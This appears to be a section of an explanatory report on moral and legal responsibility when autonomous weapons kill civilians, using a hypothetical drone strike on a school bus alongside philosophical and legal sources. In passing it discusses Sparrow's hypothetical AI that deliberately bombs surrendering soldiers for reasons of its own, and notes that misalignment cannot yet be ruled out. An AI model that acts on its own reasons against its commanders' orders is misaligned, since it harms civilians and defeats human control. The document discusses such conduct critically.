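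On the third premise, he points out that programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk. Blaming the programmers for what the machine later learned would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. On the fifth premise, he argues that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. A machine that could suffer as people do would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so replacing a soldier with it would save nobody.

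The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Few people want to put a machine on trial, and the programmers may well have done nothing wrong, but somebody always chose to launch the weapon. Sparrow concedes that an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who fires is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His premise applies only to a machine that acts on something like reasons of its own. In his example, an AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and he specifies that there was no targeting error. The known mistakes of real weapons have been much more ordinary.

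### The school bus

Suppose an army has a drone that finds and attacks troop carriers. Its developers tested it properly and froze the software before the tests, so it doesn't learn in the field. Major Dahl lawfully launches one to search a valley road for two hours. Civilians left the valley weeks ago, and she has checked that morning's satellite pictures. Then a flood closes a bridge elsewhere, so a school bus takes the valley road. The school bought the bus second-hand from the army, and it is still dull green. The drone classifies the bus as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing the driver and 18 children.

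Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, would first ask how much risk the army had imposed on people in the valley. They reject the idea that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. If a bridge collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years and a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. They call the reliability that morality requires of a system its "tolerance level".

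An autonomous weapon must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough, as an example from the philosopher James Lenman illustrates. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it fivefold for the remaining million, and only 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but the million can reasonably object that they are worse off so that others can be safer. Drones that saved lives across the country by endangering the people of one valley would be open to the same objection.

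If the drones meet both conditions, and everyone built and used them as required, Simpson and Müller would say nobody is to blame for the bus. If the drones attack civilian vehicles ten times as often as the army's limit allows, whoever built or approved them badly is to blame. We can't tell from one attack which is true, just as we can't tell from one patient's hallucinations that a malaria drug is too dangerous.

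Their reply is right about bridges, but an army would need a lot of evidence to use the same argument. It would have to compare its drones with its soldiers, which the published figures don't allow. It would also have to measure the risk to each person in the valley, which can rise with more frequent strikes even if the error rate falls. Officials who approve the drone without this evidence are gambling with other people's lives, and they would probably bear some blame for the bus even if Major Dahl did not.

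Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is partly about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI.

### What the major controlled

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues against the fourth premise. He grants that responsibility requires control and adopts a demanding definition of control. By this definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation in which she gave the order, and in none in which she didn't.

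By that definition, Major Dahl did not control whether this bus was destroyed. If the bus had left ten minutes later, the drone might have been at the other end of the valley. But she did control whether vehicles on the road faced any risk from the drone, because without her order they would have faced none. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is not excused by having no control over which captive dies.

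Unlike the killer, who wants somebody dead, Major Dahl did not want to hit a bus. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologize, but is to blame only if it was careless or reckless.

Major Dahl is similarly answerable for the launch but not to blame for the deaths. She can tell the parents why she launched the drone, what she checked and what risk she accepted, which gives them a good part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed. This seems the best reply to the fourth premise, because even on a strict view of control there is still something that the commander controlled, though it doesn't follow that anyone deserves punishment.

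### Is the gap new?

Other writers deny that autonomous weapons create any new gap in responsibility. Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller reply that it is clear who is to blame when child soldiers kill. Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent. On this view, the army is to blame for the bus if the drone was not good enough for the job, but in the case as described, the drone had passed proper tests.

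Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that it is incoherent to treat a machine as making real decisions but bearing no responsibility for them. Sparrow can reply that children make real decisions for which they are not fully responsible. Robillard's objection is more convincing against anyone who says the drone in the valley made its own decision, because it only matched a picture to a label.

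Filler thinks, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, that any responsibility gap results from an institution's choices and not from the technology. In the US Navy, a captain can lose her command if her crew negligently hits another ship while she is asleep, because she is responsible for having a competent crew. An army could apply the same rule to Major Dahl. But unlike the ship's crew, nobody in the valley was negligent, so the rule could end the major's career without showing that she had done anything wrong.

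Miller (2025) discusses an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one when nobody can intervene. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that such weapons are unpredictable are morally responsible if they deploy them anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share that responsibility. Miller holds each of them jointly responsible for the whole outcome, so no one's responsibility becomes small just because many people share it.

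Miller also suggests closing gaps by redesigning jobs. After the attack on the bus, for example, the defence ministry could appoint an official to warn targeting staff whenever the army sells old vehicles to civilians. That official would be to blame if they ignored the next sale and another bus was hit.

Champagne and Tonkens make a more drastic proposal in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who had done this would have to answer to the parents, and would have a strong reason to demand better tests beforehand. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. If the general had done everything right, punishing him might satisfy the public without being just.

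### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps with different causes. The table shows how each gap could arise in the bus case, with some details added, and lists a possible remedy.

| What is missing | How it could arise with the bus | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: someone who deserves blame | Everybody took reasonable care | Clear standards of care, so that carelessness is easier to identify |
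| Moral accountability: people who can explain their own part | Major Dahl can't say why the software labelled the bus a troop carrier | Software that its users can question, and training in its limits |
| Public accountability: officials who can explain their actions to the public | The manufacturer keeps the test results secret | Contracts that give investigators and legislators access |
| Active responsibility: people who recognize and carry out their duty to prevent harm | No developer thought to ask who buys old army vehicles | Assigning that duty to someone with the time and authority to do it |

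A remedy for one gap may not close another. Software that perfectly explained its mistake would help Major Dahl talk to the parents, but it wouldn't make anyone guilty. Punishing her wouldn't get the test results published. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single technical or legal fix, and recommend designing the people, rules and machines together so that the system responds to human reasons.

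### Blaming the nearest person

Suppose the army had also assigned a sergeant to watch 12 drones at once on a screen. Before each attack, a warning appears for four seconds, and he can press a button to stop the attack. He doesn't press the button in time to save the bus. The army can now say that a human was supervising the drone and failed.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls someone in the sergeant's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish warned that the nearest operator of an automated system may absorb the blame, despite having had little control, and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots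 had to fly by hand, which they had little practice doing at cruising altitude. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had helped make mistakes likely.

Filler describes a similar danger in armies, where operators who had no practical way to intervene are blamed while their leaders claim not to have known what was happening or been able to control it. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* is more optimistic. It considers Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. It argues that if he had believed the warning and a nuclear war had followed, history teachers would have blamed the strategists and political leaders, not him.

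Sometimes nobody is blamed at all. Central Command disciplined nobody after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike in 2021. Investigators determined not to scapegoat the sergeant could end up excusing everyone above him too.

The army could find out whether the sergeant deserves blame by testing other trained operators with the same 12 drones and the same four seconds. If most of them stop the attack, he was probably careless. If hardly any do, the fault lies with whoever designed the job and told the public it was a safeguard.

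### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made no mistakes and someone always took the blame. Suppose a drone correctly identifies the rocket commander and kills only him, and a general accepts full responsibility. These critics would still say that letting a machine choose a person to kill violates that person's dignity.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him as a subject, someone who could recognize that it is aimed at him. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues from the idea of respect that autonomous weapons differ morally from accepted ones. When the drone matches the commander to a profile, nobody has that particular man in mind, and using the drone may even express contempt for him.

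A reply published later that year under the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. For example, a gunner who shells a wood at night knows nothing about the men under the trees, yet most people who accept war accept artillery. Someone who thinks the drone violates the commander's dignity must either condemn the gunner too or explain what makes the drone worse.

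Simpson and Müller add that people will probably stop finding robots disrespectful as they get used to them, as they did with artillery. This reply is weaker because people can also get used to things that are wrong.

The comparison with artillery largely answers the objection for war between armies. The remaining worry is about killing people because they fit a profile, without considering them as individuals, but an officer who approves a name on a list after 20 seconds does that too. The objection is stronger for policing, because police have to weigh the suspect's own life, and they can't do that for someone they have never heard of.

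### When nobody is to blame

Himmelreich proposes a definition that helps separate responsibility gaps from ordinary accidents. A gap exists if nobody is responsible for what a machine does, but a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Applied to blame, this definition gives different answers for different versions of the bus example.

In the original version, a careful soldier with binoculars might also have mistaken a dull green army bus for a troop carrier, and few people would blame him. Replacing him with a drone therefore hasn't removed any blame. The deaths are a terrible accident, and the army owes the families an explanation.

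Now suppose that an engineer noticed there were no buses in the test pictures, an official approved the drone anyway to meet a deadline, and Major Dahl used last week's satellite images. Each of them made the attack more likely and deserves some blame, even if it takes investigators months to work out how much. The strike on the school in Minab seems to be a similar case, since people failed to correct a record, cut the staff who checked for civilian harm and ignored warnings.

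In a third version, the bus is bright yellow, it is noon, and children are waving from the windows. Any soldier would have recognized it as a school bus, and one who fired would deserve severe blame. The drone fires because a shadow across the roof pushes its score for "troop carrier" over the threshold. If the developers had searched hard for such failures, and the drones made people in the valley safer than soldiers would have, then no one is to blame, and this is a true gap in blame. Today's AI does fail in ways that no attentive person would, so the case isn't far-fetched. But the gap is a poor reason to ban the drones, because a ban would expose the children to a greater risk just so that someone could be blamed if they died.

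Sparrow imagines an AI that bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. This case could also leave no one to blame, but only if the AI's users had good grounds to trust it. As of December 2026 they would not have such grounds, because developers can't yet rule out misalignment. Leaders who armed such a model now would be taking a known risk and would be to blame for what it did.

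## Who can be held liable in law?

Suppose the families of the bus driver and the 18 children killed in the valley consult a lawyer. They could seek compensation from the state whose drone destroyed the bus, press prosecutors to charge Major Dahl or her superiors, or sue the company that made the drone. The lawyer would probably tell them that their best claim is against the state, but that they have almost no way to enforce it.

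### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If they violate the law of war, it owes full reparation, which can include restoring what was lost, paying compensation and formally acknowledging the wrong. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that autonomous weapons need no new rule here. Whether lawyers compare the drone to a weapon or to a soldier, the state that fields it is responsible for its attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes more difficulty when a machine acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. Crootof's view is more convincing, because Major Dahl launched the drone as an officer of the state, and the launch remains the state's act even if the result was unexpected.

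It is less clear whether the state broke the law. The drone attacked a civilian vehicle, but Major Dahl had checked the valley and had good reason to think it was empty. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. If it doesn't, the state owes the families nothing. In a later article, also titled *War Torts* (2022), Crootof calls this a "built-in accountability gap" because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians die.

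Even after a clear violation, the families have little legal recourse. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, explains that compensation under the law of war is "depersonalized", whereas human rights law lets the injured person bring the claim and receive the money. If a police drone had destroyed the bus in a European country, the families could have gone to the European Court of Human Rights themselves, as relatives of the IRA members shot in Gibraltar did. For a wartime strike, they would normally need their government to take up the case. The International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states consent, and many powerful states have not accepted its general jurisdiction.

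National courts are also mostly closed to claims against states for wartime harm. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) describes states' immunity from such claims as nearly blanket, and argues that it persists for policy reasons, not because legal theory requires it. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of wrong, but not over the military's combatant activities in wartime.

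Governments sometimes pay compensation anyway. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, but in 1996 it agreed, without admitting fault, to pay $61.8 million, a little over $200,000 for each person killed.

Armies also make voluntary payments to injured civilians and bereaved families, who cannot demand them. The United States paid about $32 million in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, according to figures Crootof cites. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) call the American system inconsistent, incomplete and arbitrary.

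### The officer and the operator

To convict Major Dahl of a war crime, a prosecutor would generally have to prove that she acted "wilfully", not just that her drone killed civilians. Crootof says a "wilful" act usually means an intentional or reckless one. An ICRC commentary describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Someone who never thinks about the result is only negligent, which an army may discipline but which is not normally a war crime.

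Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is always enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for several crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause the result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Bo cites a 2008 decision in which that court's judges required direct intent for attacks on civilians.

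The table shows how much depends on this dispute.

| What Major Dahl had in mind | If the crime requires intent | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| She had checked the valley and believed it was empty | No crime | No crime |
| She checked nothing and never thought about civilians | No crime | Probably no crime, only negligence |
| She knew the drone often mistook buses for troop carriers, thought a bus might come, and launched anyway | Probably no crime | Probably a crime |
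| She knew a bus was coming and that the drone would attack it | A crime | A crime |

A recklessness standard also needs a limit, because any officer who launches a weapon knows that it might hit a civilian. Criminal law in many countries therefore counts only unjustified risks as reckless. If Major Dahl knew that the drone hit a civilian vehicle once in 10,000 flights, few courts would call her reckless, but most courts probably would if she knew it did so once in ten. For rates in between, a court would have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and governments have not agreed on that.

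Software changes what its users know and notice, which can make an honest mistake easier to believe. If the sergeant's screen labels the bus a troop carrier with 97 per cent confidence, he has less reason to suspect it is anything else. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarizes an article by Bo, reports that even a lower standard, such as accepting a known risk, would often not be met when people work with such systems.

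Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, although failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. She thought the failures in Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the people responsible had at least accepted the risk. Her conclusion may go too far for an analyst who trusted an old record, because someone can be grossly careless without suspecting a mistake. It is more persuasive for commanders who saw warnings and bypassed them.

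The sergeant who watched 12 drones would instead face a charge of failing to stop the attack. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) considers almost the same case, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks hits a bus full of civilians. It discusses whether the operator's liability should depend on having foreseen the danger, and treats failures to act as one of the gaps in the law of war crimes. Bo expects such cases to become more common because people will increasingly supervise weapons rather than fire them. The sergeant had four seconds, so a prosecutor could hardly prove that he recognized the danger and chose to let the attack go ahead.

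### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Prosecutors might also look at the colonel above Major Dahl. Under command responsibility, a superior is liable for a subordinate's crime if the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Crootof goes through these conditions and finds that they fit badly if the "subordinate" is the drone:

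- The drone can't act wilfully, so it has committed no crime for which the colonel could share liability.
- The colonel can't punish the drone, and may be unable to stop it if it reacts faster than a person can.
- The colonel must have had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and it is unclear what that would be for a machine.

If one drone attacked a tractor last month, for example, a court would have to decide whether the attack put the colonel on notice about that drone only or about every drone of the same type. Drones that run identical software probably share the fault, so the court should treat the attack as notice about all of them.

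The Lieber Institute's article accepts that command responsibility was designed for human hierarchies, but argues that it can still cover commanders who deploy weapons with foreseeable and serious defects. Convicting such commanders makes sense, but prosecutors don't need command responsibility to do it. A colonel who knows that the drones attack buses and orders a launch on a road that buses use is reckless himself. Command responsibility is more useful when the subordinate is a person. If Major Dahl had been launching drones recklessly for weeks, and the colonel had known and done nothing, he could be liable for her crimes.

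Some lawyers want to extend the doctrine. Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would answer for what it does. Crootof objects that such proposals in effect create a crime of negligence. She would reserve criminal punishment for people who acted wilfully and deal with accidents by making states pay.

### The company that made the drone

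A programmer who deliberately programmed the drone to attack buses could be guilty of a war crime. If the fault was accidental, the families would have to sue the company, and in the United States they would face legal protections for military suppliers.

Under the government-contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier is protected from liability if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers of using it. In that case, a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward.

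Lower courts have also used the government's immunity for combatant activities to protect companies. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies involved in building the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the suit. Other appeals courts later blocked most claims against contractors that worked under military command in a war zone.

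The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this protection on April 22, 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at an American base in Afghanistan built a bomb there, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, was left permanently disabled and sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The court held, six to three, that the combatant-activities exception does not itself cover contractors, and that federal law did not block a suit over conduct the military had neither ordered nor authorized. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was liable.

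The drone maker's liability would depend largely on its contract. In *Boyle*, the court gave the example of a government contract for an air conditioner that specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet that contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so an injured person can sue over its absence. A contract that required the drone to recognize 95 per cent of troop carriers but set no requirement for buses would be similar, because the company could have met the target and also trained the software on pictures of buses. But if the army chose a low confidence threshold after the company warned that it would cause more false alarms, the company would have a good defence.

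The families' case would still be harder than Hencely's, because he sued over a contractor's supervision of an employee, while they would be suing over an attack. The company would argue that the military decided to launch, and the ruling leaves room to protect such decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could also pass a law restoring wider protection for contractors. The three dissenting judges worried that such suits would force the military to disclose sensitive documents about combat.

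### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Heller thinks the difficulty of convicting anyone is a weak objection to autonomous weapons, because soldiers' mistakes usually go unpunished too. In passages from his 2023 article that Bo quotes, he points out that a soldier commits no crime by attacking a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank", or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. He therefore thinks the gap in liability matters only if it is larger than when states use only human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

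Bo agrees that the gap already exists but doesn't accept that it is inevitable. She argues that people use the word "mistake" to cover failures throughout the targeting process. The analyst who estimated the casualties can say that the commander wanted a low number, and the commander can say that the estimate looked sound. AI adds more people who can offer excuses, including programmers and the workers who label training pictures.

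The available record, including the outcome of the Kabul drone strike, supports Heller's claim that punishment is rare. Bo found few criminal cases about how armies conduct attacks and, as of 2025, none about autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting. No such prosecution seems to have become public since. There appears to be no count of how many mistaken strikes prosecutors have examined, so nobody can calculate how often people are punished for them or compare that rate with one for machines.

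Whether machines would widen the gap also depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers make 100 wrongful strikes and courts punish somebody for two of them. If drones doing the same work make 40 and courts punish nobody, the number of unpunished strikes falls from 98 to 40, but the share rises from 98 to 100 per cent. Heller cares mainly about how many civilians die, so he would prefer the drones.

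That gives no reason to leave the law as it is, even if it answers people who would ban the weapons because of the gap. A state could use the drones and also make it easier to hold people liable, which might reduce the 40. In his 2025 reply to his critics, Heller deals with other parts of the dispute and doesn't answer Bo on this point.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Before a court can decide who was at fault, someone has to establish what the software did, and a strike in Iraq shows how hard that can be. On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away.

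Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find possible threats for the strikes. The Pentagon eventually accepted that it had killed one civilian that night. In a joint investigation with The Independent, Airwars identified him as al-Rawi and asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

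A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication" that AI was used at any point in the targeting process, then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore described.

Both statements could be true, but together they are very weak evidence. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that none had examined the technology used to select the target, so the investigators would have found no indication of AI even if it had been used.

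The case doesn't show that AI made a mistake. The software may have had no part in this strike, or it may have correctly identified the car as a target, in which case al-Rawi was a bystander whom nobody noticed. His family therefore can't tell whether to blame a program, an analyst or the officer who approved the strike. They received a letter of condolence, dated January 29, 2025, which did not explain what had happened. His brother Anmar says the American military paid them nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent gave them 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house.

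### What investigators would need

In the bus case, investigators would need the exact version of the drone's software, the images it received, the score it gave the bus and the threshold for attacking. They would also need to know what appeared on the sergeant's screen, when it appeared and what he pressed. They could then run the software again on the same images, changing one thing at a time, such as making the bus yellow. This could show them what triggered the attack, even if they didn't fully understand how the neural network works. If the army had updated the software without keeping a copy of the old version, the investigators would be testing a different program.

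Secrecy is another obstacle. The army may classify the images and the test results, and the company may treat its training data as a trade secret. The work on one weapon is also often split among several contracts. One firm might build the drone, a second supply the image classifier and a third label the pictures, while the army chooses the threshold. Each can blame the others, and a family's lawyer may not know which firms were involved. Crootof thinks courts could cope with this, since they regularly sort out who did what in criminal and civil cases. She is probably right when the court can see the records, but the al-Rawi case suggests the records may not exist.

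### What each remedy would change

Crootof's main remedy is to make states strictly liable for "war torts", a wartime version of the civil wrongs people can sue over. Her 2016 article proposes this for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, and her 2022 article extends liability to lawful acts that harm civilians. Under the broader version, the families in the valley would receive compensation without having to prove that Major Dahl, the company or anyone else was careless. If everyone had taken proper care, this proposal would help the families more than any other.

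Strict liability would also give the army a reason to launch fewer drones, because it would have to pay for every accident. If it had to pay only for carelessness, it could fly as many careful missions as it liked without compensating the victims of accidents. The strength of the incentive depends on the amount paid. At $200,000 for each death, roughly what the United States paid for the airliner, the bus accident would cost the army $3.8 million. If such an accident happened once in 1,000 flights, it would add an average of $3,800 to the cost of each flight, which might be too little to change the army's plans.

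Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that a rule close to strict liability would probably upset the existing balance of interests in the law of war. An enemy could put more civilians near its forces to make attacks expensive. More fundamentally, states would have to agree to the rule and give up some of their immunity. Crootof thinks they might if payment carried no admission of guilt, and notes that the United States offered to compensate the airliner victims' families soon after the attack while denying that it had committed a crime.

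Donilon and colleagues propose a scheme through which a country could compensate any civilian harmed by its military operations. It would follow an American programme that dates from the Second World War and compensates civilian contractors, or their families, for injuries and deaths caused by the hazards of war. A country could adopt the scheme by itself, without a treaty, but it could also cut or abolish the payments.

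Making recklessness enough for a conviction would not change the outcome of the original bus case, because nobody knowingly took an unjustified risk. It could change the outcome in the version where an official learned that the tests had included no buses and approved the drone anyway to meet a deadline. Crootof notes that it may be unfair to treat a reckless person as no less guilty than one who meant to kill. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has suggested grading the offences, so that a reckless attack would be a less serious crime. A prosecutor would still have to be willing to bring the case, and for most soldiers that would be a prosecutor in their own country.

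Naming a responsible officer for each stage would make it easier to find out who decided what. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes an April 2026 text in which the chair of the UN expert group called for "a responsible chain of command and control". Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, would extend such a chain from design and programming to the launch. In the bus case, one person would have signed for the test results, another for the threshold and Major Dahl for the launch. The families would know whom to question, but a signature wouldn't make anyone guilty. The signatures could even lead the army to blame the most junior person who signed.

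Mandatory logs would help with nearly every claim. They could show that the sergeant's warning appeared too late, which would clear him, or that the company had supplied a version the army never approved, which would weaken the company's defence. The logs would have to record which software contributed to each target, even when a person made the final decision. According to Airwars, the agency that produces Maven's imagery models already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence. If such a label had existed in 2024 and stayed with each target through to the strike report, Central Command could have told the al-Rawi family whether AI was involved. Bo also suggests audit trails that nobody can secretly alter.

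Logs are of little use to the families if only the army can read them. In Hencely's case, the Army's investigation supplied the main evidence against Fluor, but the Army was blaming a contractor. In the bus case, it would be investigating its own officers and its decision to approve the drone. An independent body with security clearance could examine the secret records and publish its conclusions, as air-accident investigators do. It could tell the families why the drone attacked the bus and whether anyone had known that it might, though it could not convict anyone or order the state to pay.
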